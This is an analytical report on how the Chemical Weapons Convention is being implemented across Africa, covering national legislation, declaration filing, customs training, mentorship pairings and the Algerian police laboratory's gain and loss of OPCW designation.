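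Low political priority fits this pattern best. *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention in Africa* (Mapako, 2024), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, lists a lack of urgency and political will among the main obstacles, along with a shortage of technical expertise. Mapako works for the African Center for Science and International Security (AFRICSIS), a research organisation. A shortage of expertise could explain why a draft law is missing or defective, but it explains less convincingly why a parliament would not act on a finished one.

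Staff turnover further delays low-priority bills, because a bill that no minister is pushing may depend on a single official. The OPCW's advice can restart the process after that official leaves, but the government may need the same advice again a few years later.

A lack of chemical industry does not fully explain the slow progress. The Comoros, Djibouti and Lesotho have little industry but have comprehensive laws, while Nigeria and Libya have large oil sectors but lack such laws. Industry gives a government more reason to legislate, but it may also mean more companies and ministries to consult.

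Conflict does not explain the differences between countries well either. Libya and Somalia have reported no law, but the Central African Republic, Mali and Sudan have comprehensive ones, while Namibia and Malawi, which are at peace, do not. The comparison shows that peace is not enough to ensure a comprehensive law, but it does not show that a parliament can pass one during a war, because some of the laws may predate the fighting.

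Outside organisations want a larger part in the work. *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025) is a statement made on behalf of VERTIC and AFRICSIS to the OPCW's annual conference in November 2025. The two organisations pointed out that the number of comprehensive laws worldwide had risen by only two in a year, and asked for coordinated, sustained help tailored to each country. They also suggested that governments pay civil society groups to provide some of this help and that African states mentor one another.

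Both organisations would benefit from such funding, but their argument is reasonable. A bill that takes ten years needs more support than a single workshop can give, and a local group can keep visiting a ministry after the OPCW's staff have left.

Mapako is more critical of the OPCW. He writes that its contact with African civil society can look like "tokenism", and he objects that member states can keep organisations out of its annual conference. He thinks these organisations are well placed to work with departments that do not treat the Convention as important.

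His main example of their influence is the Institute for Security Studies, which encouraged Angola to join and implement the Convention. Angola joined in 2015 but still had only partial legislation ten years later. The example supports the view that civil society can help bring a country into the treaty, but it is weak evidence that such groups can get a law through parliament.

### What a law leaves open

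Comprehensive legislation is a minimum, and it can go out of date. Changes to Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, took effect in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 13 of its 52 African members that national law reflected the changes or did not need amending. One more was amending its law. The remaining 38 include all the states without any law and many of the 25 with comprehensive laws.

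A partial law may still be enough to prosecute an attacker. Worldwide, 150 states report full penalties for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, 20 more than the number that have comprehensive legislation.

Having a law does not show that a government has the inspectors, police and prosecutors to enforce it, or that the government itself will obey the Convention. Sudan is one of the 25 African states with comprehensive legislation, and its army has been accused of using chlorine as a weapon in the civil war. According to allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs* (2026), American newspapers reported in September 2026 on files that describe efforts by military officials to develop such weapons. The files came from an unnamed Middle Eastern intelligence agency, so they call for some caution. If the accusation is true, Sudan's criminal penalties did not deter the army,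 and the government would have to enforce them against its own forces.

The accusations had reached the OPCW's Executive Council more than a year earlier. In November 2026 the Council was still examining them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). That month the OPCW's members approved a list of African states for the Council's next term that did not include Sudan. Rwanda also lost its place, so ordinary rotation may partly explain Sudan's omission.

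The Council first took up the matter after Mauritania, Chad and Benin formally asked Sudan for an explanation and Sudan replied. The OPCW recorded further statements by Sudan, the United States and France in March 2026. Mauritania has a partial law, and Chad and Benin have reported none. All three could still use the Convention's procedure for questioning another member, because any member may use it, with or without a national law.

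## National authority staff: courses, regional meetings and Kenya's pairing with India

A law gives a national authority its powers, but officials still have to use them. These officials may work inside a larger body with quite different duties, as in Kenya, where the national authority is housed in the Kenya Nuclear Regulatory Authority.

### A year's work

The staff's main deadline each year is 31 March, when the declaration of the previous year's activities under Article VI is due. It covers plants that handle scheduled chemicals, national totals for those chemicals, including imports and exports, and "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals outside the schedules. The staff have to find out which companies do any of this and then collect their figures. If no law requires companies to report, the staff depend on them to provide the information voluntarily.

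States with Schedule 1 facilities must also file a forecast by early October, and states with Schedule 2 or 3 plants must file one by 1 November. South Africa is the only African state on the lists of forecasts for 2026 in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For the other 51 African members, the March deadline is the main one each year.

Sending the declaration can also be a problem. Most declarations are classified and traditionally travel by diplomatic pouch, which causes delays. Since 2014 the Secretariat has offered a secure electronic system as an alternative. In April 2026 it had 137 active users in 69 countries, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). Only 9% of those users, or about 12 people, were in Africa, which has 27% of the OPCW's members.

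After declarations are submitted, the Secretariat writes to exporting and importing countries that reported different figures for the same trade. In 2025 it sent such letters to 44 states through the electronic system alone. National authority staff then have to go back to the company or the customs service to find the error.

The Convention requires only 120 hours' notice of an inspection at most plants, and the inspectors then have up to 24 hours on site. National authority staff must alert the company, arrange access and provide an escort who knows the rules. India's national authority (NACWC) has a guide for its escort officers and encourages them to study the OPCW's handbook on declarations. The UK government (2016) published a guide for companies, with separate advice for each type of plant and a flow diagram of the process. A country with an inspection every few years would need something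 similar, because its staff may not remember the last one.

The staff also have to keep other ministries informed, because the national authority cannot draft a law or obtain trade figures alone. This work has no deadline, so it is easy to put off.

### Courses and regional meetings

Africa's share of the OPCW's training rose from 15.8% in 2019 to nearly 27% from 2020 to 2022, about the same as the region's share of the membership (OPCW, 2024).

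Little of this training seems to deal with declarations. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) lists several events in 2024 at which the Secretariat promoted the filing deadlines. They included a worldwide course on Article VI and a regional one for Latin America and the Caribbean, but no such course for Africa. In April 2025 the Secretariat ran an online course on declarations and inspections, which staff from four African states attended.

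Four out of 52 looks like a poor turnout, but only ten African states declared any activities for 2024, so four could be reasonable if the right people came. A country that has never filed an annual declaration probably has the most to learn from such a course, because its officials may not know that they have anything to declare, but it may also be the least likely to apply.

The Secretariat also consults individually with national authorities that have trouble identifying declarable activities, collecting the data or preparing the forms. A country with two or three relevant companies probably gets more from this than from a general course.

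The regional meetings reach more countries. Twenty-one African states attended the online meeting in June 2021 (OPCW, 2021). Staff can also attend the yearly worldwide meeting in The Hague and a separate meeting with the chemical industry, which took place in Doha in October 2024.

For the 2026 meeting in Monrovia, the OPCW invited each country to send one delegate and offered to pay for travel, hotel and meals. The three-day programme included question-and-answer sessions on declarations and inspections, and delegates could ask for private consultations with Secretariat staff. National presentations were to last seven minutes. The working languages were English and French, so an official who speaks only Portuguese or Arabic would have had trouble following.

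A meeting like this is a good way to hear about new rules and get to know colleagues from other countries. It is less suitable for teaching someone to compile a declaration, which takes practice with real figures. When a country sends one delegate, only that person has the new knowledge at first.

The OPCW has offered donors little to fund in this area. According to its *Africa Bulletin* (OPCW, 2025), the ten special projects it announced in 2024 would cost nearly €2.5 million and cover control of chemical transfers, emergency response and laboratories. National authorities are not one of these areas, although better control of transfers might help them indirectly. The OPCW's regular budget is therefore likely to keep covering most of the cost of training their staff.

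### The National Implementation Framework

The Secretariat is also helping Kenya, Mauritania, Togo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe draw up a National Implementation Framework, which the OPCW describes as a comprehensive, step-by-step guide to carrying out the Convention.

A written guide has an advantage over a course because it stays in the office when an official leaves. It could also show a new minister which steps the country has completed and which come next. But it cannot supply the money or authority to carry out those steps.

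The six countries start with different records of filing declarations, as well as different laws. Only Kenya and Mauritania filed an annual declaration for any year from 2023 to 2025, and Mauritania reported that it had nothing to declare. Work on the frameworks was still under way in May 2025, so it is too early to expect results. Declarations from Togo, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe would be an early sign of progress, even if those countries had nothing to report.

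### Kenya and India

The OPCW's Mentorship/Partnership Programme pairs a national authority at an early stage with a more experienced one. The best-documented African example is the pairing of India with Kenya, which has plans for AI data centres.

Kenya's pairing with India began with online meetings in 2023 on subjects Kenya had identified as priorities, according to the High Commission of India in Nairobi's *Visit of a delegation from India’s National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention*. An Indian delegation then visited Kenya from 3 to 7 June 2024. It met officials from the national authority, the foreign and interior ministries and the attorney general's office, and people from the Technical University and the chemical industry. The Indian officials shared their experience of applying the Convention, including how to draft the necessary laws and regulations.

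This mix of people is useful because the attorney general's office would have to draft a new Kenyan law and companies would have to supply the data. A foreign delegation gives a small national authority a reason to bring them together.

Four officials from Kenya's interior ministry made the return visit to India from 23 to 27 September. On the first day, Indian officials explained how their country prepares its Article VI declarations and demonstrated their online systems. Sharma (2024) reports in *International Mentorship/Partnership Programme (INDIA and KENYA)* that the Kenyans were impressed and very keen to automate their own work. Sharma was one of the Indian presenters, so his account may be a little generous.

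Kenya probably does not need software on this scale. India declares Schedule 1 facilities, Schedule 2 and 3 plants and other chemical production facilities. Kenya declares only other chemical production facilities and its national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, and a good spreadsheet could probably handle these. The advice on legislation seems more valuable, because Kenya has been working on a law since at least 2007.

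Kenya's filing dates show no effect from the visits, because Kenya was already filing on time. It filed its declaration for 2023 on 27 March 2024, more than two months before the Indian delegation arrived, and met the deadline again in 2025 and 2026. Its declarations for 2023 and 2024 cover the same categories. The pairing may have made the figures more accurate, but the filing lists would not show that.

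The OPCW described the pairing as "successfully conducted", which shows that the visits took place. A law would be better evidence that the pairing worked, but Kenya had not reported one by the end of July 2025, ten months after the second visit. That is a short time for legislation, and Kenya may yet pass a law that draws on India's advice. Even then, it would be hard to say how much the pairing contributed, because the Secretariat also gave Kenya individual help with national implementation in 2024.

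Sri Lanka is a possible comparison because its national authority also made a return visit under the programme, which the OPCW (2025) reported alongside Kenya's. Sri Lanka filed two days late in 2024 and on time in the next two years, but that difference is too small to attribute to anything.

### Other pairings

In mid-2025 the OPCW was preparing a similar pairing between the United Kingdom and Ghana. Ghana would be a better test of pairing than Kenya, because it filed no declaration for 2023 or 2024 and missed the deadline for 2025. If it started to file after working with British officials, the change would be easy to see. At first, Ghana would need help finding out whether it has anything to declare more than it would need Britain's experience with inspections.

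Algeria and Morocco have also offered to act as mentors. The Secretariat was still promoting their offers in 2025, which suggests that the two countries had not yet found partners. They look like good choices because both filed on time in each of the last three years. They also declare the same categories as Kenya, so their methods may suit a small office better than India's, and they could work in French or Arabic.

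The first African pairing, between Algeria and Niger in 2011, is a reason for modest expectations. Niger has since abandoned its draft law and started again, and it filed no declaration for 2023 or 2024. Niger has also had a coup and a long insurgency, so we can infer little from these setbacks about the quality of Algeria's advice, but they do suggest that the effects of a pairing may not survive a change of government.

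### Which African states file declarations

Every African member has made the initial declaration that the Convention requires of new States Parties. Far fewer make the annual declarations. The African figures below are counts of the names on the OPCW's lists. A country with nothing to declare can tell the OPCW so in a "nil" declaration, which is voluntary.

| Year covered | African states declaring activities on time | Late | African nil declarations | World, declaring activities on time |
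|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 68 of 88 |
| 2024 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 69 of 90 |
| 2025 (at the deadline) | 6 | – | 2 | 66 |

The ten states that declared activities for 2024 were Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Mauritius, Morocco, Nigeria, Seychelles, South Africa and Tunisia. Eight declared on time, or 80%, compared with 77% worldwide, so African states that file are about as punctual as other members. The test is lenient, though. In its report for 2023, the OPCW counted a whole declaration as on time if any part arrived by the deadline. Punctuality also does not show that the figures are complete.

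More seriously, I suspect that some of the 39 African members that filed nothing for 2024 have declarable trade that nobody has identified, though many probably had nothing to declare. Mauritius and Seychelles both reported national totals for Schedule 3 chemicals, while Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Tanzania, which have much larger economies, filed nothing. It seems unlikely that all three import less than two small island states do.

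Libya's declarations may be incomplete in a similar way. Libya reported other chemical production facilities for 2023 and 2024 but gave no national totals for scheduled chemicals. The undeclared imports discovered in 2007 may have stopped or fallen below the reporting limits, or the Libyan authorities may still be failing to detect them.

Nil declarations are useful because they show that somebody in the country has at least considered the question, but they don't guarantee compliance. Sudan filed one for 2024 more than a month before the deadline, and that declaration would not have had to include the chlorine its army is accused of using.

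There is no clear upward trend. Tunisia met the deadline in 2026 after missing it in the two previous years. Ethiopia, Libya and Seychelles filed on time in 2025 but not in 2026, though they may have filed later or had nothing to declare. Nigeria had not filed either, but it warned the Secretariat in advance that it expected difficulties, as the OPCW asks states to do. Only two other countries, Ireland and Singapore, gave such a warning, which is a small sign that Nigeria's national authority is working.

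### Inspections in Africa

The OPCW (2025) reports 200 inspections of industrial sites worldwide in 2024. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 137 at other chemical production facilities.

It is unclear how many of these inspections took place in Africa, but states' declarations show that routine industry inspections can happen in only a few African countries. No African state declared a Schedule 2 plant for 2023 or 2024, so the 42 Schedule 2 inspections were almost certainly elsewhere. South Africa was the only African state with a Schedule 1 facility or a Schedule 3 plant. Six African states declared other chemical production facilities: Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco and South Africa. The OPCW also made two inspections in Libya in 2024 at former chemical weapons plants that had been converted to peaceful use.

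Inspection training therefore prepares most African national authorities for something that may never happen. A challenge inspection could in principle take place in any member state, but nobody requested one in 2024. It would make sense to give most of these offices a short written guide and concentrate practical training on the six countries with plants.

### When trained staff leave

In its sixth phase, the programme tried to deal with staff turnover through the database of trained people that each national authority is supposed to keep. A new official could use it to find a colleague who knew how to prepare a declaration, even if that person had moved to another ministry.

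This plan's weakness is that the office losing its staff also has to maintain the database, and it is unclear how many national authorities maintain one. India demonstrated several systems to Kenya, including the OPCW Training Management System. Judging by its name, it tracks this kind of information, and it may be the part of India's software most useful to Kenya.

The Secretariat could take on some of the work by sending each country an updated list of names once a year. It should already have many of them, because national authorities have to endorse applications for events such as the Monrovia meeting through the OPCW's online system. The Secretariat also runs an OPCW Africa Network with more than 1,250 members, but that is a forum for chemists and others interested in the Convention and does not replace a national register.

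Some countries file irregularly, as one would expect if their offices depend on one or two people. Namibia sent a nil declaration nine days late for 2023, none for 2024, and one on time for 2025. Burkina Faso was on time for 2023, a few days late for 2024, and absent from the list at the 2026 deadline. Nil declarations are voluntary, so neither country broke a rule, and the gaps may have other causes.

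The Secretariat can make up for some of this lost memory because it keeps earlier declarations. In 2024 it contacted eight states worldwide that had declared activities for 2022 but not for 2023, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. A state that has never declared any will not get this reminder.

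## Customs officers: from single courses to training the trainers

A national authority can declare its country's chemical imports only if somebody, usually a customs officer, has recorded them. Most of the officer's work is reading shipping documents and spotting the few that matter among thousands of ordinary ones, and the officer may never see the chemical itself.

### What an officer has to check

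The officer first has to work out whether the cargo is a scheduled chemical. Names are unreliable, because one substance can have a systematic name, an abbreviation and several brand names. The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), an American catalogue of substances, gives each substance its own registry number, which is much more reliable and normally appears on the safety data sheet.

The importer's paperwork also carries a tariff code from the Harmonized System, the classification of goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains and nearly every country uses. Customs computers can pick out shipments by code. But governments use the codes mainly to charge duty and compile trade statistics, and many codes cover a family of chemicals.

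The documents to check depend on the chemical's schedule. Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals may move only between States Parties, and for Schedule 1 both governments normally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. A Schedule 3 chemical going to a country outside the Convention needs an end-use certificate, in which the buyer's government names the chemical, the quantity, the purpose and the end user, and promises that nobody will re-export the goods.

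Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the Convention, so most African officers will rarely see an end-use certificate. An officer in Mombasa is more likely to see one, because many of South Sudan's imports come through that port.

The Convention leaves each state to decide whether a company needs a permit to import a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. In a country with no law requiring one, a customs officer may have no permit to check and no clear power to hold the cargo.

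### An example shipment

Suppose a gas company in Ghana buys 40 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine, the chemical the Libyan official named in 2007, from a supplier in Belgium. Gas plants use it to remove acidic impurities, but it is in Schedule 3 because it can also be used to make a nitrogen mustard, a blister agent.

1. Before the ship reaches the port of Tema, the company's agent files an import declaration under tariff code 2922.17 and attaches the invoice and the safety data sheet.
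2. The customs computer flags the code. An officer finds the CAS number 105-59-9 on the data sheet and looks it up in a list of scheduled chemicals.
3. The officer checks whether Ghanaian law requires a permit and, if it does, whether the company, quantity and dates match. The shipment needs no end-use certificate, because both countries are States Parties.
4. The officer compares the documents with the containers, takes a sample if something looks wrong, and releases the cargo.
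5. Customs sends the national authority the name of the chemical, the quantity and the country it came from.
6. The national authority adds the 40 tonnes to Ghana's other imports of the chemical that year. The total exceeds 30 tonnes, the reporting limit for a Schedule 3 chemical, so it belongs in the declaration due by 31 March. Belgium reports the export, and the Secretariat compares the two figures.

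The tariff code is an obvious weak point. Code 2922.17 covers only methyldiethanolamine and one other chemical, both in Schedule 3, so little can go wrong if the agent uses it. But before the 2017 edition of the Harmonized System, methyldiethanolamine came under a code for "other" chemicals of its type, most of them in no schedule. An agent who copies an old invoice may still use that code, and the computer will then miss the shipment unless customs has set it to flag the old code too. Flagging the old code will also stop a lot of harmless cargo. If the supplier has blended the chemical with other ingredients, the right code may be one for miscellaneous chemical preparations, which covers a wide range of products.

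Countries can also get the quantities wrong. If two companies import 20 tonnes each, neither shipment exceeds the limit but the national total does, and only an office with records of both can add them up.

Even careful officials in Ghana and Belgium may report different figures. If a cargo leaves Antwerp in December and arrives in January, the two countries count it in different years. One country may report the weight of a solution and the other the weight of the pure chemical in it. If goods only pass through Tema on their way to Burkina Faso, Belgium may name Ghana as the destination, but Ghana correctly reports nothing because transit does not count as an import. If Ghana files no declaration at all, as happened for 2023 and 2024, the Secretariat has only Belgium's figure.

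Most mismatches probably have ordinary explanations like these. But a diverted shipment would look much the same in the figures, so someone has to check the ordinary cases too.

### Single courses, 2014 to 2022

The Secretariat at first taught customs officers directly. According to the OPCW's *Sub-regional Training for Customs Authorities on Technical Aspects of CWC Transfers’ Regime* (2014), 51 people from 23 States Parties in North, West and Central Africa attended a four-day course in Dakar in March 2014. A course for eastern and southern Africa followed in Centurion, South Africa, from 15 to 18 July. WMD Africa Files (2014), a blog on weapons of mass destruction in Africa, reported that this course drew 38 participants from 18 States Parties and two countries then outside the Convention, Angola and Egypt. Norway paid part of the cost.

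The OPCW (2014) announced a customs course in which officers would learn the rules and the online databases, practise identifying chemicals, and compare problems with colleagues from the region. According to the OPCW, the Secretariat returned to Centurion in October 2015 with a similar course, designed in cooperation with the WCO, in which officers also compared how their countries reported imports and exports. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2015/259* (2015) also lists a regional customs course under the Africa Programme, so the EU may have paid for the second Centurion course.

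These are sensible things to teach, and four days is probably long enough to teach them. The method's weakness is that it reaches few people. Both courses in 2014 trained about two people per country, while a customs service can have hundreds or thousands of officers, spread over ports, airports and land borders, and it moves them between posts. Neither of those two people was likely to be on duty when a scheduled chemical arrived, so their training was probably of little use unless they taught their colleagues or worked in an office that set the rules for the whole service.

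Online teaching made the courses larger, but they still reached only a few officers per country. In August and September 2020, more than 100 officers from 38 countries worldwide took an online course that the OPCW (2020) ran with the WCO. A shorter course in May 2022 had 58 participants, an average of fewer than two from each of 34 countries, 11 of which were African. It included exercises, quizzes and a discussion of common errors in import and export reports.

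### Teaching the academies

The alternative is to train the people who teach at a country's customs academy. They then write a module on the transfers regime, add it to the curriculum and teach it to every new class. A hypothetical academy with 200 recruits a year would reach more officers in one year than Dakar and Centurion did together. It could also teach in the officers' working language and use the country's own forms.

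The Secretariat and the WCO planned to hold a course of this kind in The Hague in September 2022 for 40 academy staff from all regions. The same month, in its list of lessons from the fifth phase, the OPCW said that building up institutions was more effective and lasted longer than training individuals. Its example was a plan for developing a particular laboratory as it prepared for a test. This seems likely to hold for customs too, but the OPCW offered no evidence from customs, and a customs service is a much larger body to change than a laboratory.

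Canada's grant of March 2022 paid for an African version, called peer-to-peer training for customs training institutions, which cost EUR 215,712. The Secretariat scheduled the course for Nairobi from 10 to 12 October 2023. It was meant to give African countries a lasting ability to train their own officers, and to bring customs services and national authorities into closer contact. The course evidently went ahead, since by mid-2025 the OPCW had completed all of the first seven funded projects except the French-funded one in West Africa.

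Donors have favoured customs work. The ten special projects on offer in 2022 included three for customs: the peer-to-peer training, a regional conference and a course for laboratories. Together they were expected to cost EUR 462,112, and all three found a donor. The two projects for African parliamentary institutions still had no donor that August. A course is easier to fund than a law because it has a set date and budget and doesn't depend on a vote.

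The regional conference took place in Brazzaville from 23 to 25 May 2023, with American funding. It brought together 53 customs officials and national authority staff from 27 African states. Having both groups there matters because step 5 of the Ghanaian example depends on two offices that may otherwise have little reason to talk to each other.

In December 2024 the Secretariat, the WCO and Angola's national authority held a workshop in Luanda for customs academies in Portuguese-speaking countries, most of them African. Ten years earlier, Angola had attended the Centurion course before it had joined the treaty. Using Portuguese helped, because academies can adapt the teaching material without first paying for a translation. But Angola had only a partial law to implement the treaty, and most other Portuguese-speaking African states had a partial law or none, which limits what an academy can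 tell its recruits about their powers.

The Secretariat still teaches some courses directly. In May 2025, at its technology centre near The Hague, it taught 25 participants from nine English-speaking African states to detect and identify suspicious chemicals. According to the OPCW (2026), the workshop covered "other toxic chemicals" as well as those the Convention controls. Academy courses limited to the transfers regime would leave out unscheduled chemicals such as chlorine.

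A chemical supplier who knows the trade may notice that an order makes no sense for the buyer, even when the paperwork is correct and gives a customs officer little reason to suspect anything. At a workshop in Nairobi in February 2025, experts agreed on draft guidelines to help suppliers check who their customers are. The guidelines are aimed at small and medium-sized companies and at countries with limited resources.

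### Laboratories that serve customs

Documents can be wrong or forged, and many scheduled chemicals are clear liquids that look like harmless ones. An officer with doubts can use a hand-held detector, if the post has one, or send a sample to a laboratory. The laboratory must identify the chemical correctly, and quickly enough that containers do not pile up at the port, but it does not need OPCW designation for this work.

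The Secretariat has run several courses for chemists in such laboratories. The American-funded course, planned for Warsaw in October 2022, had 20 places for Africans and a budget of EUR 81,400, or about EUR 4,000 per chemist. A second Warsaw course, in May 2023, included one chemist each from Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Tanzania. Germany paid for an African course in Athens in May 2025. In November 2025, four trainers from China taught 11 chemists from 11 countries, four of them African, at the OPCW's centre.

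One trained chemist helps a laboratory more than one trained officer helps a customs service, because samples from the whole country may come to the same laboratory. But the laboratory loses this benefit if its only trained chemist leaves, and it gets little from the training while its instrument is broken.

### Targets and results

The OPCW set three customs targets for the sixth phase (2023 to 2025). The last column shows some of the activity the OPCW has reported for each target.

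| Lasting result wanted | Target | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| States able to enforce the transfers regime | 15 | 27 states at Brazzaville (2023); nine at the workshop near The Hague (2025) |
| States that train their own officers in it | 8 | Courses for academies in Nairobi (2023) and Luanda (2024) |
| States with laboratories that support customs | 15 | Chemists from four African states at Warsaw (2023) and from four at the OPCW's centre (2025); African course in Athens (2025) |

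There appears to be no published count of how many states reached any of the three. The OPCW reported in June 2025 that the Luanda workshop had strengthened the participating countries' ability to enforce the regime, but did not say what it based this on. Its March 2026 report on counter-terrorism, which covers the twelve months from 5 February 2025, lists the customs events and gives attendance for some of them.

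There also appear to be no published figures on how many shipments the trained officers later stopped or seized, how many permits they checked, or how many declarations their countries corrected. Governments may have reasons to keep seizures confidential, but those reasons apply much less to a yearly total of corrected declarations.

The first and third targets would be hard to assess in any case. The Secretariat gave a baseline for laws but not for any of the customs targets, so a country such as South Africa could count towards the 15 without having changed anything. The phrase it used for enforcement, "robust capacities", is also vague. The target for academies is much easier to check, because someone could telephone eight academies and ask whether the module is on the timetable.

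Annual declarations offer a rough check on the first target. Only ten African states declared activities for 2024, and three more reported having none. If 15 states were enforcing the regime by then, at least two of them filed nothing. That is possible, because nil declarations are voluntary, but the declarations do not suggest that working controls had spread much beyond the states that already filed.

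A better measure would be the number of mismatches between African import figures and other countries' export figures, before and after an academy adopts the module. The Secretariat already has the data, since it writes to governments about these mismatches every year. The number might rise at first, as officers began to record trade that nobody had noticed, so it would take several years to interpret. In 2025 the Secretariat held two workshops on resolving mismatches, one for the Middle East and West Asia and one for Latin America and the Caribbean, but none for Africa.

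Outside observers still see a lack of efficient border control and detection, which InDepthNews' *Strengthening the Chemical Weapons Convention* lists among the problems the sixth phase was supposed to address. The article gives no figures either.

### Post-training action plans

The Secretariat finds out what happens after a course mainly through post-training action plans. In the fifth phase, it also sent participants letters urging them to report to their employers and pass on what they had learned. A good action plan for a customs academy instructor might include a date for the first class and a named contact at the national authority.

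The regional meeting in Monrovia was to discuss how far customs trainees had carried out these plans. The OPCW scheduled the session for 10 June 2026, with presentations by the Secretariat and two African states. It described the assessment as preliminary, more than three years after the sixth phase began. No account of the presentations appears to have been published, so it is unclear which two states spoke or whether any academy now teaches the module.

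Two presentations of about seven minutes each could not have covered many countries. The OPCW had also asked national authorities to volunteer to present, and those with progress to report are the most likely to do so. The Secretariat's own presentation would be more informative, especially if it included the number of trainees who had replied.

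## Laboratories: how an Algerian police institute gained OPCW designation

The OPCW needs stronger evidence about a chemical than a customs officer does, because its findings may support an accusation that a government has used chemical weapons. It therefore relies on national laboratories that have passed its tests, called designated laboratories.

Matching results from laboratories in different countries are harder to dismiss than a result from the OPCW's own laboratory alone. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the samples these laboratories test can come from chemical plants, storage depots, investigations of alleged attacks, and visits that a government has requested. In 2024, for example, Ukraine handed over samples from an incident in its Dnipropetrovsk region, and the OPCW reported that two designated laboratories found the riot control agent CS in them. The OPCW does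 not disclose which laboratories take part in a particular case.

In April 2024 Algeria's National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology, which belongs to the gendarmerie, joined the OPCW's network of designated laboratories. That met the sixth phase's target of one newly designated African laboratory, but by March 2026 the institute was no longer on the OPCW's list.

### How a laboratory qualifies

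The OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental samples, such as soil and water, and for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine. Algeria's designation was for environmental samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives three conditions:

1. The laboratory holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international quality standard for testing laboratories, and the accreditation covers chemical warfare agents and related compounds.
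2. It has taken part in at least three of the last five official proficiency tests.
3. In its own three most recent tests, it has earned three A's, or two A's and a B.

The OPCW runs two environmental tests a year. For each one, an experienced laboratory prepares samples by adding a few chemicals to soil, water or some other material. Participants do not know which chemicals were added. According to conference slides by Atas, each participant receives two sets, each with a sample, a "blank" of similar material with nothing added, and a control. The blank helps analysts recognise substances that belong to the material itself.

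Participants have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Britain's defence laboratory describes working weekends and long hours.

Many of the added chemicals are traces that a weapon would leave behind. The test that ended in March 2026 included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water, and pinacolyl methylphosphonate, which forms in the same way from the nerve agent soman. To get credit for each chemical, a laboratory has to name it correctly and supply enough data to prove the identification, normally from more than one analytical technique.

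| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| A | All the added chemicals, with sufficient data |
| B | All but one |
| C | More found than missed |
| D | Fewer than half |
| F | A false positive, or a late report |

A laboratory that reports even one chemical that is not in the sample gets an F, however many of its other answers are right. This is harsh but sensible, because a false positive in a real investigation could help to convict an innocent government.

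Suppose an accredited laboratory takes seven tests in a row:

| Test | Rating | Last three ratings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | – | Not designated |
| 2 | A | – | Not designated |
| 3 | B | C, A, B | Not designated |
| 4 | A | A, B, A | Gains designation |
| 5 | A | B, A, A | Keeps it |
| 6 | B | A, A, B | Keeps it |
| 7 | B | A, B, B | Faces suspension or withdrawal |

The laboratory missed one chemical in the seventh test, as it had in the sixth, which gave it two B's in three tests, one more than allowed. The OPCW would then stop sending it real samples. A laboratory cannot protect its status by avoiding tests, because it normally has to take at least one every calendar year. A C, D or F counts against it until it has taken three more tests, or for about a year and a half if it skips none.

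### Ten years' work in Algeria

The institute already did forensic work for the courts and had the support of the Ministry of National Defence. According to its account in the OPCW's Africa Bulletin, it began analysing chemicals related to the Convention in 2014, with designation as a long-term aim. It spent "considerable financial resources" on modern instruments and staff training, but does not say how much. OPCW experts later visited and concluded that it had the necessary infrastructure and a good deal of relevant knowledge.

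The institute's chemists then took eight of the OPCW's easier competency tests, earning grades from good to very good. Some also held specialised fellowships at VERIFIN, a Finnish institute that is a designated laboratory and trains many of the OPCW's course participants.

In 2016 the institute applied for twinning, an OPCW scheme that pairs a laboratory with a designated one for staff exchanges and practical training. It waited until 2021 for a partner, the German armed forces' research institute for protection against chemical and other weapons. German specialists helped the Algerians improve their existing procedures. The formal agreements followed only on 16 May 2023, but the OPCW says Germany had already advanced the money for online meetings and training in Algeria.

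Algeria's national accreditation body approved the institute's work on these chemicals in 2022. The institute then took three consecutive official tests. The first ran from October 2022 to March 2023, according to the OPCW (2023), so it ended before the twinning agreements were signed. In April 2024, the OPCW (2024) reported that the institute had identified all six chemicals in the third test and earned an A. The institute gained its designation that same month.

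The effort took ten years, including about 18 months for the final round of tests. The institute says it succeeded "notably" in three official tests, the minimum for designation, so it may have attempted earlier ones. In November 2024 it shared the OPCW–The Hague Award, partly for its help with training courses and CHEMEX Africa.

### "For the first time since 2006"

The OPCW has described the Algerian laboratory's designation in two slightly different ways. Its 2025 report on the programme says that an African laboratory was designated for the first time since 2006. The Africa Bulletin says that Africa *has* a designated laboratory for the first time since 2006, and that such laboratories are "now again" on every continent.

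Algeria's was not the first African designation. The more natural reading of the Bulletin's wording seems to be that an earlier African laboratory held the status until 2006 and then lost it. The OPCW does not name that laboratory. South Africa's Protechnik is the obvious candidate, given its long experience, but that is only a guess.

### How Algeria lost the status

The institute identified seven of eight chemicals in the test that ended in March 2025 and earned a B (OPCW, 2025). In the next test, from April to August 2025, it correctly identified six of seven, but it also reported a sulfonic acid that was not among the added chemicals. The OPCW classed this as a false positive and gave the institute an F (OPCW, 2025). The institute did not take part in the following test. The OPCW's list of 23 March 2026 includes 29 laboratories in 24 countries, none of them in Africa.

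The F is the most likely reason for Algeria's absence from the list, though the list includes no explanation. The institute should not have lost its place for skipping the next test, because it had already taken one in 2025. Even without the false positive, its designation would have been at risk, because identifying six of the seven chemicals would have earned it a second B in a row, as in the example above.

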